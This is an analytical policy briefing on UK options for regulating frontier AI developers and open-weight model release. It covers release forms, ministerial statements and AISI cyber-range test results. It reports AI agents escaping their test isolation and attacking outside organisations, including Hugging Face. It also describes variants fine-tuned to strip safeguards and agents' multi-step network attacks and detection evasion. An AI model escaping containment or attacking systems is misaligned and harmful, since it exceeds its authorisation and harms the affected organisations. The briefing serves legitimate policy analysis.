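# Whether and how the UK should intervene on highly capable AI systems, including their open release

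## What is the UK deciding, and what is open release?

The United Kingdom has no law specifically for companies that develop the most capable AI systems, and no law on whether those companies may publish such a system for anyone to download. Both issues have been before ministers since February 2024, when the then government accepted in a consultation response that binding rules might prove necessary and asked whether some capabilities should "trigger controls on open release".

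The UK has two decisions to make. The first is whether to regulate developers by statute, instead of relying on voluntary arrangements under which they let a government institute test their models. The second is whether to put conditions on open release, which means publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that anyone can download them. Parliament could require every developer to test for dangerous capabilities without restricting publication, or it could restrict the publication of a few models and impose nothing else. In practice the two choices interact, because a developer can fulfil a duty to watch for misuse, repair a fault or switch a system off only if it still controls the model, and it does not control the copies people make once it has published the weights.

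Both decisions concern frontier systems. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) counted a model as frontier AI if it could handle many different kinds of task and was at least as capable as the best models of the day. The official phrase for them is "highly capable general-purpose AI systems", which excludes a model built for one field, such as biology, even if it outperforms human experts there. The department thought such a model was more likely to fall within an existing regulator's remit.

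The definition also moves with the technology, so a rule that covered only the frontier, read strictly, could exclude a published model that is a year behind the leaders, even if it is stronger than anything available when the department wrote its definition. Models with published weights have tended to trail the best closed ones, by 5 to 22 months according to a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI.

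### Weights and fine-tuning

An AI model of this type is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a much shorter program for combining them. During training, the developer's computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Producing the weights takes enormous computing resources, but copying them is no harder than copying any other large file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power, owned or rented, can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

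Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own customer correspondence to make it a better support assistant, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so whether safeguards can withstand it matters a great deal in the debate over publishing weights.

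A *system* includes the model and the software around it, such as filters that block certain requests and logs that record what users ask. Those filters and logs stay on the developer's computers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only what the model learned in training.

### From closed to open

The most closed option is for a developer to keep a model for its own staff. The developer may then give access to selected testers or customers after checking who they are and what they want the model for. A hosted service widens access to the public. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and send back only the answers. Many developers also license cloud companies to run a model for those companies' customers. All of these options count as closed because the public never holds the weights.

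An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, usually on a repository such as Hugging Face, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Most of these are far less capable than frontier models. Even among the ten most downloaded, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others, so conditions aimed at the most capable models would not affect most open releases. A fully open-source release also includes the training data and code, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. Outsiders can then study how the developer made the model and, with enough money, rebuild it. Companies often call a release "open source" when they have published only the weights. The distinction matters for transparency but much less for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

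A developer can use staged release, taking these steps one at a time, from testers to vetted users to the public, as evidence of safety accumulates. This is useful because the developer can stop or turn back, which the last steps do not allow.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The developer | Monitor each user, change the safeguards, cut off one user or all | Undo help the model has already given |
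| Public hosted service | The developer | Monitor use, patch the model for everyone at once, withdraw it | Know every user's identity or intent |
| Licensed host | The developer and the host | Supply a patched version, enforce or end the contract | See all use, or switch the model off without the host |
| Open-weight | Anyone who downloads them | Publish a better version, warn users, sue over the licence | Monitor, patch or recall copies |
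| Fully open-source | Anyone, along with the data and code | The same as for open-weight | The same, and it cannot keep its method to itself |

When a developer licenses other companies to host its closed model, it has less control over the model than the word "closed" suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, told MPs on the Commons business committee what they would do if British intelligence agencies or the government's testing institute warned them that a model was dangerous. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish account of the session, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company could halt the training or deployment of a model it controlled, or decline to release it, but that it does not always control a model that someone else makes available. Anthropic's representative promised to withdraw a model on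 convincing evidence, with the same reservation. Shutting down a closed model may therefore require several companies to co-operate, though a government can at least find out which ones.

With open weights there is no such list. A developer can ask a repository to delete the files, but copies on private machines remain. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel cite allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they also reported thousands of variants on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss, a model OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI had delayed that release for extra safety tests. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of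 similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each company decided for itself, and the second of the UK's two decisions is essentially whether that should continue.

### Five points at which a state can act

A government can intervene when a developer trains a model, uses it internally or releases it, when other businesses distribute it, and when somebody uses it.

A simple measure at the training stage is a power to stop a training run. In November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended giving a new regulator the power to pause high-risk training and testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

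AI models can cause harm before release, while only their developers are using them. Outsiders most easily overlook this stage because nobody can buy the models yet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. A law that applied only from release would have come too late to prevent this. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, also argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom's proposals include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input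 (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

The state can also intervene at release. A law might require an independent safety assessment before a developer gives the public access, and let a regulator delay or prohibit the launch if the assessment goes badly. A regulator could still order changes to a hosted model after launch, but release is the last point at which one decision can affect every copy of an open-weight model.

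Distribution covers the businesses between developer and user, including repositories. OpenAI separates inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which offer models or applications to end users, and it wants governments to require both to secure the systems they control. A simple measure would be to order a repository to take down a named model. That would slow the model's spread and make casual downloading harder, but it wouldn't affect copies already made.

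Measures at the point of use govern what people do, whichever model they use. For example, Parliament could make it a crime to use AI to prepare a cyberattack. Regulators also already have relevant powers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can require a manufacturer to take an unsafe medical device off the market, whether or not it contains AI.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that UK laws covering AI apply mainly at deployment, and that regulators lack the power to test a system before release or prevent its release. This is partly deliberate. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, wrote in a parliamentary answer in September 2025, available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government believed most AI systems should be regulated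 at the point of use. That approach is reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical device, because the harm depends on the setting, which the regulator knows.

It works less well for a general-purpose model. In a hypothetical example from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British vendor, which built it on a foreign developer's model trained on biased data. A rejected candidate claims discrimination. The law commonly places liability on the last business in the chain, in this case the accountancy firm, which is the least able to find or fix the fault. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards. Several arise before a model reaches any user: weak controls on training and internal deployment, no required proof of safety before release, and too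 little protection where a release is irreversible.

### Who does what in British AI policy

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on AI since 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists where the department's work went. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute. The renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took science and innovation, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took online safety and telecoms. Kanishka Narayan, the minister of state for AI, attends Cabinet. He holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

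It is less clear which department would write an AI bill. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, a trade-press account, puts AI regulation with the business department, but the Cabinet Office's list of transfers does not include it. Later, in November 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Prime Minister Burnham.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier systems and researches their risks. It is not a regulator and has no statutory power. Developers work with it voluntarily, and its evaluations do not certify any system as safe.

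The sector regulators enforce existing law in their own fields. Ofcom covers communications and online safety, the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority covers financial firms, and the Competition and Markets Authority covers competition and consumer protection. In 2024 the government asked fourteen such regulators to publish their plans for AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body co-ordinates them.

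Select committees are cross-party groups of parliamentarians that question ministers, officials and companies and publish recommendations, which the government must answer but need not accept. The business committee opened its inquiry into AI safety in October 2026. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), describes a first session with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then the developers, then AISI and senior officials. The committee chairs also meet as the Liaison Committee to question the Prime Minister. Lynch and Corbett reported in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that Burnham, at his first appearance there, admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and said he was now extremely relieved to have done so.

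### Three routes to a new law

Ministers introduce government bills, which normally become law because the government controls most of the House of Commons' time and usually has a majority there. A single bill can create a regulator, fund it and define new offences. No government has yet introduced such a bill for frontier AI.

An amendment changes a bill already before Parliament. Any MP or peer can propose one, which makes it the quickest way to force a debate. It must fall within the bill's scope, and both Houses must agree to it. Peers can insert an amendment against the government's wishes and the Commons can remove it, sometimes over several rounds. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, AI and copyright dominated such an exchange over the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

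A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. It competes for limited debating time and rarely becomes law without government support. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest in a succession of such bills seeking to curb AI development. The bill's sponsor, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI, which it defines as a system capable of causing serious damage to the UK's security. It would also let the government restrict the precursors of such systems. The Commons listed it for second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November 2026. It has no government backing, and Mondaq thought it unlikely to go much further.

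## What has the UK government said it will do?

The government says it will legislate on AI "wherever necessary". As of December 2026 it has not announced a bill or said what would make a law for frontier developers necessary. Ministers were closer to a definite commitment in 2024 than they are now. In February 2024, two prime ministers ago, the government gave its fullest account of when Britain should legislate and what it might do about open release.

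### The white paper and its exception

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its plans for AI regulation in a white paper. Instead of creating an AI regulator, it proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields, in effect regulating AI at the point of use. The principles were safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. They had no statutory force, although ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to them after a trial period.

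The consultation on the white paper drew 409 written responses. Over half of respondents thought the principles would cover the main risks if regulators implemented them effectively. Most supported the legal duty, and about a third wanted further statutory measures. In its February 2024 reply, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology declined to rush into introducing even the duty. But it made an exception to its general approach for highly capable general-purpose systems, and its reasons for doing so are also reasons to regulate developers.

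A single general-purpose model can be used in products across many sectors. If its outputs are biased, it could lead to discrimination in both healthcare and recruitment, but no single regulator's remit covers the model itself. Regulators also struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train such models. Most of those rules apply to the businesses that deploy AI, like the accountancy firm with the biased recruitment tool, so the developer could remain unaccountable even if every sector regulator did its job well.

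In 2024, voluntary commitments were supposed to fill that gap. Seven companies had published safety policies before the AI Safety Summit that Sunak hosted in November 2023, and leading developers had promised AISI priority access to their systems. The department valued these promises but gave reasons to doubt they would be enough. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and their commercial incentives might not match the public good. Voluntary arrangements would also become much harder to run if more firms built highly capable systems. The department concluded that all jurisdictions would eventually want "targeted mandatory interventions" on how companies design, develop and deploy these systems.

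The department also outlined how such rules might apply to a small number of developers, with thresholds that ministers would adjust as the technology advanced. The first thresholds might combine the computing power used in training with the model's results on tests in particular areas of risk. Developers above these thresholds might have to disclose information about their training data, meet requirements on risk management and corporate governance, or take steps against misuse and bias. The department left open when it might be necessary to pause development and whether the law needed to apply to developers abroad.

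### The conditions for a law

Sunak had said he would not "rush to regulate", and the department turned that reluctance into a set of conditions. It would consider binding measures only if:

- existing mitigations were no longer adequate;
- it had identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- it was not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would implement voluntary measures effectively;
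- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively;
- it was confident that mandatory measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

The department feared that a premature law would fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. Those fears are reasonable, but its conditions must all be met, and it did not say what evidence would satisfy them.

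The condition about voluntary measures is probably the easiest to meet. Because it refers to "all relevant parties", one important developer refusing to co-operate would be enough to meet it. If foreign companies count as relevant parties, DeepSeek and Alibaba arguably met the condition in 2025 by publishing models without presenting safety evaluations comparable to OpenAI's.

The condition about effectiveness is much harder to meet. It requires ministers to be confident that a law will work before they have tried it, and they may never have that confidence about laws covering model weights published abroad. Ministers could use the same list of conditions to justify either acting or waiting.

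### Open release in the 2024 response

The department said that openly releasing models had, overall, been good for innovation, transparency and accountability, and that a degree of openness would remain critical to scientific progress. It also said that the risks needed to be limited. It saw an "emerging consensus" that governments should explore pre-deployment testing and risk assessment for the most powerful systems, including those that a developer might release openly.

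The results of those tests could affect which forms of release were open to the developer and what precautions it had to take first. A model that showed no dangerous capabilities might go straight to publication, while one with worrying results might be limited to a hosted service. This resembles staged release, with the government involved in setting the stages. But the department committed only to exploring the idea. It did not propose to make the tests compulsory or say who would decide that a result was bad enough to rule out publication.

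The government left several questions for later work. Besides the question of triggers, it asked what harm would result from controls on open release, how to set the thresholds and which controls were possible. It said it was working with the open-source community and wanted options that would minimise the damage to valuable open-source activity.

The department said it would consult experts in summer 2024 on interventions for highly capable systems, "including questions on open release", and publish an update on new responsibilities for developers by the end of the year. It also promised a series of expert discussion papers. Sunak then lost the general election of July 2024, and it is unclear whether the department published the update.

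### Labour's promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, the new government was more cautious, saying it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for those developers. Even so, the debate seemed to have moved from whether to legislate to when. Mondaq wrote in 2024 that it expected a dedicated AI bill, but it was still waiting for one in September 2026.

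In the meantime the government changed its emphasis, and in February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It promised in a statement to Parliament that the institute would take a leading role in testing models, "open or closed", from any country. Parallel Parliament (2025) dates the statement, which is also available from UK Parliament, to 24 February. Ministers accepted that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risk. However, they were describing a research programme, and developers had no new duty to take part in it.

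Ministers postponed the bill during 2025 and had backed away from it by December. That month, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025), a second debating chamber where they can question a minister but cannot vote on the subject. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied for the government.

Narayan said in a parliamentary answer that September that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. This was consistent with the 2024 response, as Sunak's ministers had said much the same about the large majority of systems. For the remaining few, the Conservatives had argued that binding rules would eventually be necessary, whereas Labour had promised to write them.

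Competition for investment probably contributed to the delay. After Brexit, Britain presented itself to technology companies as more lightly regulated than the European Union, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Early in 2026 OpenAI pulled out of a planned British data-centre project, citing regulation and high energy costs. Narayan denied that either was prohibitive. Ministers could expect similar complaints if they revived the bill, although OpenAI's withdrawal doesn't explain why they shelved it.

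The next King's Speech was in May 2026. Four months later there was still no AI bill, and Keir Starmer was no longer Prime Minister. Peers complained that the comprehensive AI legislation they had expected from his government had never arrived.

### The change of tone in 2026

Andy Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, having said little about AI. About two weeks later, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and attacked outside organisations, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if necessary. According to IT Pro's *Reports*, he said ministers would "of course" look at regulation if it seemed the right mechanism, but that the priority was public safety and he did not want to obsess over the mechanism.

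He also defended the voluntary system, saying that only the UK and the US had access to frontier models before release. That is a substantial achievement for an institute with no legal powers, and a clumsy law could reduce that access if companies responded by giving AISI only what the law required. But developers can already withdraw access, and The Straits Times also noted Washington's willingness to cut off foreign access to the most advanced models.

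In September the government went a little further and accepted that its existing framework might not always suffice. But it would not back the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and it rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency. Mondaq objected to a purely British switch because it could work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. That is most obviously true of a model that runs abroad or whose weights are already public, but the objection is weaker against a power over data centres in Britain.

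On 8 October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the UK government was presenting itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Four days later Narayan gave his fullest statement of policy, at Imperial College London. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he promised, but he said the government would not look to law alone. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he argued that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children working in mills, he said, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate began to address this with just four inspectors.

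This argument has some merit, because a regulator that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous will enforce a testing duty badly. Britain has spent money on learning to tell. AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But Narayan's example also weakens his argument, because the inspectors of 1833 had laws to enforce and AISI does not.

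In his strongest words, the minister told companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This was a request, and he named no penalty for ignoring it. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) lists the measures announced with the speech. The government was exploring whether to strengthen parts of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect essential services such as hospitals from AI-related risks. Officials were working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. AISI would also publish an initial view of the areas where it wanted progress on technical standards.

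Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, objected that the announcement created no new power, set no timetable and placed no obligation on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). The measures Tech.eu describes support her objection. Changes to the cyber bill might eventually produce new duties, but the government was only exploring them, and their stated purpose was to protect essential services.

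At least one senior minister has considered a stronger position. Digit.fyi obtained a draft speech in which the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, was to argue that voluntary commitments from technology companies were no longer enough and that the world needed binding international guardrails. She was also expected to propose regulation that could adapt as AI capabilities developed, possibly including more rigorous testing of large language models before public release. Ministers often change speeches before giving them, so the draft is better evidence of the arguments inside government than of government policy.

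### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham himself took up the subject on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee. He read MPs parts of a letter from AISI. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, Lynch and Corbett reported. Burnham said the technology had reached a tipping point and called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street set out as follows:

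- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain could turn some of these into domestic law without waiting for anyone else. Duties to report incidents and to admit independent inspectors are familiar kinds of regulation. Burnham instead asked the companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's expertise, and set out to win agreement to a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. International rules would bind more developers than British ones could, if governments agreed to them. But the G20 includes the United States,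 whose president, Donald Trump, has dismissed the need for such guardrails.

The legislation Burnham did promise is on cyber security. He said the government will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and will table an amendment committing the government to review whether the bill's rules should also cover government services. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

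The press treated the evidence session as a real change in Burnham's priorities. The Financial Times called it a significant shift for a prime minister who had seemed to see AI as largely peripheral in July. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, which collected the commentary, added that, judging by his first four months, his timeline could also change dramatically.

### What is policy, and what is not

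| Status in December 2026 | Measure | What ministers have said |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Regulation by use, through existing regulators | It remains the general approach but may not always suffice |
| Policy | Voluntary testing by AISI | It will continue, and other countries can draw on AISI's expertise |
| Policy | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The government will pass it |
| Policy | International guardrails | Britain will seek agreement through the G20 in 2027 |
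| Under consideration | Compulsory testing before deployment | The government will look at it if regulation seems the right mechanism |
| Under consideration | AI-related changes to the cyber bill | The government is exploring them |
| Shelved | A bill for developers of the most powerful models | Labour promised it in 2024; it has no timetable |
| Rejected | A kill switch; a ban on superintelligence | The government does not support either |

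Narayan promised to legislate wherever necessary but did not attach the promise to a bill for frontier developers, so it counts as an intention to consider legislation. It means the developers' bill is shelved but not ruled out, and a minister could bring it back without contradicting anything the government said in the autumn.

The table omits controls on open release because no minister appears to have proposed or rejected any since 2024. The only mention of open models in the February 2025 statement was that AISI would test them. AISI can test a model before publication only if the developer gives it early access. After publication, a bad result can still inform defences, but it is too late to prevent the release.

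Narayan came closer to addressing open release at Imperial College. He said that increasingly capable models "are distributed openly", which made it impossible for Britain to be an isolated island. He drew a conclusion about diplomacy and turned immediately to the G20. His advice that a company withhold a system whose risks it cannot control would apply especially to open weights, but he did not distinguish between publishing a model and hosting it. Burnham's hope of keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors is also relevant to open weights, but his office's account of the four guardrails does not mention open release.

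Some commentators want the government to go in the opposite direction. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd in December, suggested that Britain could narrow the gap with the United States and China by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres.

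## What dangers do the most capable systems pose?

People who call for intervention usually cite three dangers: cyber attacks, the use of a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop it. Burnham based his warning of a tipping point on AISI's research into how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

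The evidence is by far the best for cyber attacks. For biological weapons, there is good evidence about models' knowledge but very little about what that knowledge enables people to do. AI agents (models connected to software that lets them take actions, such as running commands or sending messages) have already attacked real organisations without authorisation, but the best-documented cases happened during tests, which were often badly configured.

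### Cyber attack

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A model must steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps, including mapping the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, up from 14 in the abstract of its original paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

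For each attempt, AISI gives the model a computer with standard hacking tools and lets it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI then counts the steps the model completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so a model can get credit for progress without finishing. Partial credit was needed at first because no model came close to finishing. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. Using more tokens improved results considerably and required no skill from the person running the model.

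AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete attacks, which came in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later results.

| Model | Developer | Published | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 0 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Anthropic | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
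| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the difference between three successes and six could be luck. But other results also suggest improvement. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a range simulating an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability.

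The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. It starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, and its designers built in a route to the database. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route and runs software that automatically detects and blocks attacks on individual machines. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.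 GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

The five-hour figure in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Many criminals could afford $168, but they would also need the model without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test.

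The network was also easier to attack than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines meant to block them. AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the network had no human defenders, cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network might still be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget or a human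 guiding the model could produce better results.

Tests on real products avoid some of these problems. Irregular, a security testing company that worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a modern phone. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI claims more in *Path to Astra*, which describes a complete takeover of a computer through its browser and concludes that the model meets the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

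It is still unclear whether the models can avoid detection. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that frontier models were far from reliable attackers. They missed hidden ways in, their results varied widely between runs, and they left warning signs when they faced defences. The Zero Energy results suggest that its finding about reliability is out of date, but Zero Energy had no security team to notice the warning signs. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. An organisation with people watching its network is therefore probably much safer than the range results suggest, though many organisations have nobody doing this.

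### Recorded cyber attacks

In late November 2026 an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham told MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that his statement was not based on a completed forensic investigation, and that the government had not identified the tools. Benefit payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that it had lost customers' data. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission.

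Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising such attacks. The NCSC said that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and their AI tools gave them no capability that ordinary attackers lacked. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

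A sceptic could conclude that Britain's problem is security more than AI. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, partly agrees. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, he blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Better security would help against all four, whether or not the attacker used AI.

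But even old methods become more dangerous when AI reduces the time and skill they require. Many badly protected organisations have probably escaped attack because nobody skilled thought them worth the time, and automated attacks take away that protection. AI also makes defence easier. Over two weeks, AISI used frontier models to search its own research platform for faults and found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Finding a fault helps only if somebody then fixes it, and a hospital may take much longer to update its systems than an attacker takes to exploit the fault.

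### Biological and chemical weapons

On AISI's test questions, frontier models have far surpassed human experts in biology and are quickly catching up in chemistry. The experts, who had doctorates or equivalent experience, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI has also seen models improve considerably at writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. There is some evidence of intent to misuse these capabilities. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

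Making a weapon takes more than getting answers to questions. A person must also obtain materials, carry out delicate work by hand and recognise when it has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether AI helps with this practical work in a randomised trial of 153 novices, comparing people who had AI models with people who had only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed a whole series of laboratory tasks. AI gave no measurable advantage, as 5.2% of the AI group completed the series, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

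This is the best evidence that fears about novices are overstated, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. The percentages represent four of 77 people in one group and five of 76 in the other, and a trial with so few successes can easily miss a moderate benefit. The researchers also estimated that participants with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical individual task. That estimate had wide uncertainty and came from an analysis done after the fact, so it justifies a larger trial but doesn't prove that AI helped.

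The trial's models date from mid-2025, and models can improve a lot in a year. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed 73% of them a year later. Laboratory assistance may not have improved as much, because a hacking agent can test its ideas thousands of times on a computer, while a novice has to do experiments by hand. But a null result with the older models cannot settle what 2026 models can do, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of them.

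The trial's participants were also novices. Someone with laboratory training already has the manual skills that novices lack, and may need only the specialist knowledge that models excel at providing. A trial with trained participants could find a larger effect, or none if they already knew enough to find the information themselves.

For now, the case for acting on biological weapons rests on how many people an attack could kill. Nobody has shown that current models make an attack much more likely. The evidence on chemical weapons is weaker still, since most of it consists of scores on test questions. It is reasonable to take precautions against a catastrophe before anyone has proved it is likely, but ministers should say openly that they would be acting on a possibility.

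### Loss of control

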